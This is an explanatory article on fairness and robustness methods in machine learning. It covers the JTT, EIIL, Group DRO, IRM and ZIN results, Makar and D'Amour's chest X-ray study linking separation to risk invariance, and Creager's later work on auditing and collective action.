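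On Waterbirds the researchers settled on T = 60 and λ = 100. Setting λ to 1 would give plain ERM. They tested JTT on two image datasets and two text datasets, with these worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | ERM | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
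| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mentions of identity | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO on average, and its average accuracy was about 4 points lower than ERM's. A later comparison, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), reports a slightly lower worst-group accuracy for JTT on Waterbirds, 83.8%.

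On Waterbirds, JTT's first model misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of its errors, which implies about 257 errors. Repeated 100 times each, the misclassified images fill roughly 85% of the second training set. More than half of them were waterbirds on water, where the background is a reliable clue. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of waterbirds, which are 23% of the training images. When they removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. JTT therefore corrects for a rare label as well as for a misleading background.

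JTT and EIIL can start from the same split of the training data. EIIL's gradual search for a split was slow on CivilComments, which has 269,038 training comments, so Creager and colleagues put the reference model's errors in one environment and its correct predictions in the other. From such a split, JTT repeats the errors λ times, a fixed number that someone has to choose, and minimizes the average loss, while EIIL passes both parts to a robust learner such as Group DRO, which adjusts their weights during training.

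The published results don't show whether EIIL or JTT works better. On Waterbirds, the ERM baseline is 12 points higher in the JTT paper than in the EIIL paper, and the Group DRO result is 7 points higher. The JTT paper's Group DRO figures include an adjustment that favors small groups, and Liu and colleagues tuned their ERM model for worst-group accuracy.

### The labels that tuning still needs

Neither method uses group labels to train the final model, but both papers relied on them, or on test data, to choose settings. Liu and colleagues found that tuning JTT without group labels, for average instead of worst-group accuracy, lowered its worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. JTT needed few group labels for tuning, though. With 119 labeled validation images from Waterbirds, it reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy, and with half as many it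 reached 76.0%.

That is a much smaller demand than labeling a whole training set. A lender that generally may not ask about race might be able to collect a small sample for compliance testing. But someone still has to know which groups to label, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult in practice. Two 2026 papers still use EIIL and JTT as baselines under these conditions. *ProME* classes them as methods that use group labels only for validation, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* tunes both for worst-group accuracy on validation data.

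Creager and colleagues call their results optimistic for the same reason. On Adult-Confounded, they tried 20 random settings for each method and kept the one that did best on the test set. On Waterbirds, they reused Group DRO settings that earlier researchers had chosen with a validation set in which the minority groups were more common. On CivilComments, they chose the settings, including those of the reference model, by worst-group validation accuracy.

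Creager and colleagues selected a reference model for CivilComments that gave the same answer for every comment. Its errors were all the comments of one class, so EIIL's two environments were the toxic and the nontoxic comments, and the method reduced to Group DRO with class labels as groups. JTT produced a similar split. For every identity, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in its error set as in the training data, while nontoxic ones almost disappeared, so its first model must have labeled nearly everything nontoxic. Liu and colleagues add that balancing the two classes is enough to match Group DRO on this dataset. The gains on CivilComments are therefore evidence for balancing toxic and nontoxic comments, but little evidence that either method can discover demographic groups.

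### When the reference model is already right

EIIL depends on a reference model that has learned the wrong feature. Creager and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST by varying the share of flipped labels. With more than 20% flipped, EIIL matched or beat IRM. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM generalized well and EIIL failed.

The reasoning behind EIIL's success also explains this failure. If only 5% of labels are wrong, shape predicts the label 95% of the time and color 85%, so ERM learns shape. Its errors are then the mislabeled images, so shape agrees with the label in one inferred environment and disagrees in the other, and IRM discards it as unreliable. When the researchers replaced the reference model with one programmed to use only color, EIIL did well at every noise level.

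In his thesis, Creager says that EIIL offers no "free lunch", because it replaces the environment labels with an assumption that the reference model is not robust. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) notes that EIIL can be much weaker without a strongly biased reference model. Creager and colleagues suggest choosing a reference model whose accuracy drops sharply on validation data with the expected kind of shift, which requires some knowledge of the shift.

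Pooled data alone isn't enough to determine which feature is spurious. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) built a version of Colored MNIST in which color is the stable feature and shape the spurious one. Color agrees with the label 85% of the time in every environment, while shape agrees 80% and 70% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. When the training environments are pooled, color, shape and label have the same joint distribution as in the original dataset. EIIL again discarded color and scored 17.8% on the test, compared with 80.1% for ERM and 84.7% for IRM, which had the environment labels.

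## What Creager concludes for trustworthy machine learning, and later tests (2022–2026)

After EIIL, Creager began to teach the exchange between fairness and robustness as its own subject. In December 2022, he gave the robustness part of a NeurIPS tutorial on fairness, alongside Golnoosh Farnadi and Q. Vera Liao. His thesis followed in 2023, and in March 2024 he gave a guest lecture in a University of Toronto course. The slides for both talks include the question "Under what settings are fair learning and robust learning equivalent?" He answers it only in part, and later work has made the answer more precise.

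### Biased data as a distribution shift

According to Creager, robustness research can give fairness researchers a more precise way to state problems. For example, he restates the complaint "My data is biased; let's collect more" as a claim about covariate shift: the model will receive inputs that the training data cover poorly, but P(Y | X) stays fixed, so better coverage of P(X) should help.

Once the assumption is stated, people can check it. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier was trained on few images of dark skin. If doctors diagnosed those images as accurately as the rest, adding more images of dark skin should help. But if a hiring model learns from managers who rated women below equally good men, the ratings themselves are wrong, and ten times as many records would only make the model reproduce the managers' judgment more accurately.

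In his thesis, Creager describes any gap in a model's performance between groups as a difference in performance between two shifted distributions. For example, if 80% of the training examples come from group 0 and 20% from group 1, the model's error on group 1 is also its error on a test set that has shifted to 100% group 1. This description is true by definition, whatever caused the gap. If the records on group 1 contain too little information to predict the outcome, the gap still counts as sensitivity to subpopulation shift, but no robust training method will make the predictions for that group accurate.

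Creager's thesis also explains why a high average score reveals little about such gaps. Many different models can fit the same training data equally well but may behave very differently once the data change. Creager calls the prediction problem "underspecified". Adding a fairness requirement to narrow the choice introduces its own ambiguity, because people disagree about what fairness means.

The tutorial extends the comparison to individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar predictions. Formally, for any two people x and x′:

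|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Here d measures how different the two people are and L is a constant. Methods that protect an image classifier against tiny changes in its pixels aim for the same kind of smoothness, with d as the size of the change. Creager points out that the difficulty then lies in choosing d, since someone still has to decide which applicants count as similar.

In the other direction, he recommends that robustness researchers borrow from fairness the methods that work without group labels, including ARL and EIIL.

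### Min-max fairness

The 2020 comparison table had no fairness counterpart for Group DRO. In the tutorial, Creager presents a criterion that fits the blank, min-max fairness, and cites two papers on it from 2020 and 2021:

minimize over f: max over a of E[loss(f(X), Y) | A = a]

He offers it as an alternative to requiring equal loss in every group, which may do "unnecessary harm" to better-off groups. Suppose a lender can choose among three models. Group 0 makes up 80% of applicants, and the data on group 1 are too poor for any model to get below a 25% error rate on that group.

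| Model | Error, group 0 | Error, group 1 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 14.0% |
| B | 12% | 25% | 14.6% |
| C | 25% | 25% | 25.0% |

ERM selects model A. An equal-error rule selects C, which more than doubles group 0's error compared with B and leaves group 1's error unchanged. Min-max fairness allows both B and C, because each has a worst-group error of 25%. Choosing only from the Pareto front, a further condition that the tutorial mentions, rules out C. The Pareto front is the set of models that no alternative can improve on for one group without doing worse for another.

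Model B still leaves a gap of 13 points, which anyone who objects to unequal error rates in themselves will not accept.

### What better generalization cannot fix

Creager opens his tutorial slide on fairness as OOD generalization with the caveat "not the whole story!" and adds that the definitions of the task and the target variable "matter a lot". His standard citation for this point is Obermeyer and colleagues' study of a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. If one group of patients receives less care for the same illness, even a perfect prediction of its costs will understate its needs.

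A second limit is that a model that doesn't rely on demographic information may be less accurate on average. Ignoring a shortcut such as the background of a bird photograph improves accuracy when the backgrounds change. But demographic information may keep predicting the outcome because, as Creager writes in the thesis, "we live in a stratified society" in which social status is often a strong signal. If the correlation is stable, developers can't justify the loss of accuracy on grounds of robustness and need an ethical or legal reason.

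Both talks repeat the earlier warning against "solutionism", describing fairness as "not a problem to be 'solved' by Comp. Sci. alone". The slides list journalism, auditing, policy and community organizing as other approaches. In the last chapter of the thesis, Creager goes further, suggesting that the most consequential research question may be which predictive models people should build at all. He complains that the label "Fair ML" hides what systems do, because it covers both lending and facial recognition for law enforcement.

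### When equalized odds and robustness coincide

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, worked out exactly how a fairness criterion relates to robustness in anti-causal problems, where the label causes the input. For example, pneumonia produces the signs of disease on a chest X-ray. The patient's sex also affects the image. Makar and D'Amour assume that sex and pneumonia correlate in the data without either causing the other, and that a model could in principle isolate the part of the image that pneumonia affects, which they call X*.

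They then let the correlation between sex and pneumonia change in any way, but keep fixed the overall rate of pneumonia and the appearance of X-rays for each combination of sex and diagnosis. A model is risk invariant if its average loss is the same under all these shifts. The fairness criterion is separation, a stricter form of equalized odds that requires the whole distribution of scores for each true label to be the same for both sexes.

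Separation guarantees risk invariance. A model that misses pneumonia in 10% of the women who have it and 30% of the men will miss 12% of cases overall if 90% of pneumonia patients are women, but 28% if 90% are men. If the model missed 20% of cases in both sexes, its overall miss rate would be 20% whatever the proportion of women.

A risk-invariant model does not always satisfy separation, because risk invariance requires only the same average loss for both sexes within each diagnosis, and two different distributions of scores can have the same average loss. But the best risk-invariant model, which predicts the probability of pneumonia from X* alone, satisfies separation. In this setting, then, requiring separation may reduce accuracy on data like the training set, but it does not reduce the best performance that is stable across the shifts.

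Makar and D'Amour tested this on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. They kept 21,232 studies that showed either pneumonia or no abnormality, and removed healthy women from the training data until women made up 90% of the pneumonia cases and 10% of the healthy ones. With pneumonia in 30% of the sample, about 79% of the women and 5% of the men had the disease. They trained four versions of a standard image network:

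- one with no fairness or robustness penalty;
- one with a penalty for demographic parity;
- one with a direct penalty for separation, which compares the sexes within each diagnosis;
- one with a robustness penalty, which reweights the examples so that sex and pneumonia no longer correlate, then compares the sexes overall.

The fourth method weights each example by P(y)P(v)/P(y, v), where v is the patient's sex. An X-ray of a man with pneumonia gets a weight of 6.6, and one of a woman with pneumonia gets a weight of 0.38.

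The share of women among pneumonia patients ranged from 10% to 95% across six test sets. The unpenalized network did best on data like the training set but deteriorated quickly as the correlation between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed. The robustness penalty did worse than both the unpenalized network and the direct separation penalty on data like the training set, but better than both on the test sets least like it. It also came closer to equalized odds than the separation penalty, which targets that criterion directly. Makar and D'Amour attribute this to small samples. A training batch of 64 images included, on average, only about two of men with pneumonia, too few for a reliable comparison within that diagnosis.

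The parity penalty failed differently, because its network learned to offset the real difference in disease rates by using sex in the opposite direction. Makar and D'Amour prove that the best risk-invariant model violates demographic parity whenever sex and pneumonia correlate.

The same example complicates the match between IRM and group sufficiency, the closest in the 2020 table. When an X-ray has no useful evidence either way, the best risk-invariant model gives it a score of 30%, the overall rate of pneumonia. But among training patients with such X-rays, about 79% of the women and 5% of the men have the disease. The score satisfies separation but badly violates group sufficiency across the sexes. So the fairness criterion that goes with robustness depends on what causes what and on which relationship is expected to change.

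Makar and D'Amour describe cases where their assumptions fail. Heart conditions look very different on children's and adults' electrocardiograms, so a model can't separate the signs of disease from those of age. In other problems the input causes the label, as when environmental exposure leads to heart disease, and demographic parity can then be compatible with a related form of robustness. The shifts in the X-ray test came from resampling one dataset, so the test confirms the theory when its assumptions hold but doesn't show how often they hold in hospitals.

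### Fair models in new conditions

Separation survives the shifts in the X-ray example because the images for each sex and diagnosis stay the same. Fairness is less secure under other criteria or other shifts. Suppose a lender approves every applicant with a steady job, and half of each group has one. The approvals satisfy demographic parity. Then a recession hits an industry that mostly employs people from group 1, and the share of that group with steady jobs falls to 30%. The approval gap is now 20 percentage points, even though the model and the chance that someone with a steady job repays haven't changed.

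LAFTR has the same weakness, because its guarantee depends on an adversary failing to tell the groups apart, and the adversary is trained only on data from the training distribution. In the thesis, Creager argues that LAFTR should still have some natural robustness, because averaging the loss within each group works like the weights in the X-ray experiment and imitates data in which group and label don't correlate. But he calls this robustness "somewhat limited" and cites proofs by Lechner and colleagues that fair representations can fail under worst-case shifts. One such shift reverses which group is privileged, so that the group once associated with loan approval no longer is. Creager considers some of these cases unrealistic, but he still recommends that anyone who deploys a fair representation first work out which shifts are likely, or test how easily someone could manipulate it.

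According to the slides, combining fair training with DRO helps, but the evidence came from "mostly simulated studies". Li and Zhang likewise tested their 2024 method, which aims for both fairness and robustness, on synthetic data and handwritten digits. In the 2024 lecture, Creager listed the same three open questions as in 2022: how to measure the shifts that matter for discrimination, how to build causal models of data bias in practice, and how to keep fair models fair when the distribution changes.

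### Robust learning with and without environment labels

Robustness methods have also had trouble with distribution shift, the problem they were designed for. Creager and colleagues acknowledge a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which neither IRM nor other invariance methods consistently beat ERM on image classification when the researchers chose every method's settings carefully and fairly. Part of the difficulty is that held-out training data reliably identify the best settings only if the test data come from the same distribution, which these methods do not assume.

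An algorithm that sees only inputs and labels, with no environment labels, also cannot tell which process produced its data. A general theorem shows that for any pooled dataset with stable and spurious features, a different process could have produced the same data with a different set of stable features. The experiment in which Lin and colleagues swapped the roles of color and shape illustrates this theorem.

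Lin and colleagues propose to use extra information z that often comes with the data, such as the date or location of each example. Their method, ZIN, learns a function ρ(z) that assigns examples to K environments, and trains the model against it:

minimize over the model, maximize over ρ: R + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(shared classifier) − Rₖ(classifier fitted to k)]

R is the overall loss and Rₖ the loss in environment k. The bracket measures how much environment k would gain from its own classifier, which is large when the model relies on features whose meaning varies between environments. EIIL assigns each example to an environment separately and can use the example's label, which is how it made a stable feature look unstable in the swapped dataset. ZIN can split the data only by z. It outperformed EIIL and did about as well as IRM with the true environments, but someone has to supply a z that tracks the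 relevant shift. A lender that can't record race may know each application's branch and date, but these may have little to do with how its model fails.

Specialized training may not be necessary. In his thesis, Creager discusses evidence that networks trained with ERM learn more than shortcuts internally, even when their predictions rely on shortcuts. Developers with some labeled data from the new setting may therefore need to retrain only the last layer. Eyre and colleagues found that networks trained with IRM also learn shortcuts internally, but that the last layer usually filters them out. Creager advises considering whether labeled data from the target setting are available and whether further shifts are likely after deployment.

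### From training models to user action

Creager ended the 2024 lecture with foundation models, large networks that developers train on web data and adapt to many tasks. These models contain stereotypes, and his earlier remedies transfer poorly to them. The 2019 method that let users delete sensitive attributes needed labels for those attributes, which nobody has for a web-scale dataset. In his thesis, Creager suggests correcting such models after training with human feedback, but warns that improving a model's score on a measure of bias in its representation may not reduce the disparities in its predictions.

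His later work partly continues this argument. Creager lists a 2025 workshop paper led by his student Joshua Hill, *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. In in-context learning, a trained model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Least squares is the textbook way to fit a line to points, and with clean data it recovers the right line wherever the points lie. If transformers, the networks behind language models, use a different method, as they do according to the title, then their accuracy on familiar prompts is weaker evidence of their accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

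*Say It Another Way*, which Creager's group presented at a 2026 language-processing conference, addresses auditing rather than training. It presents a framework for testing language models with automatically generated paraphrases based on users' own perspectives. The 2022 tutorial describes a similar test, in which swapping "he" and "she" in a sentence shows whether a model depends on gender. An auditor can run such tests without access to the training data.

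The thesis also discusses collective action, in which people who can't trust a model's owner to treat them fairly may coordinate to change the data the model learns from. Creager and Zemel had argued in 2021 that people denied a loan may achieve more together than alone when the lender keeps updating its model. Hardt and colleagues later showed theoretically that small groups can have a disproportionate influence on a model.

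Two of Creager's 2026 papers develop this idea. *Crowding Out The Noise* studies collective action under differential privacy, a training technique that adds noise to limit the influence of any one person's record. *Test-Time Collective Action* concerns efforts to correct harms by changing the inputs of a model already in use. In both papers, users cause the distribution shift on purpose. A developer who trains a model to ignore unfamiliar patterns in the data could also be training it to ignore these users.
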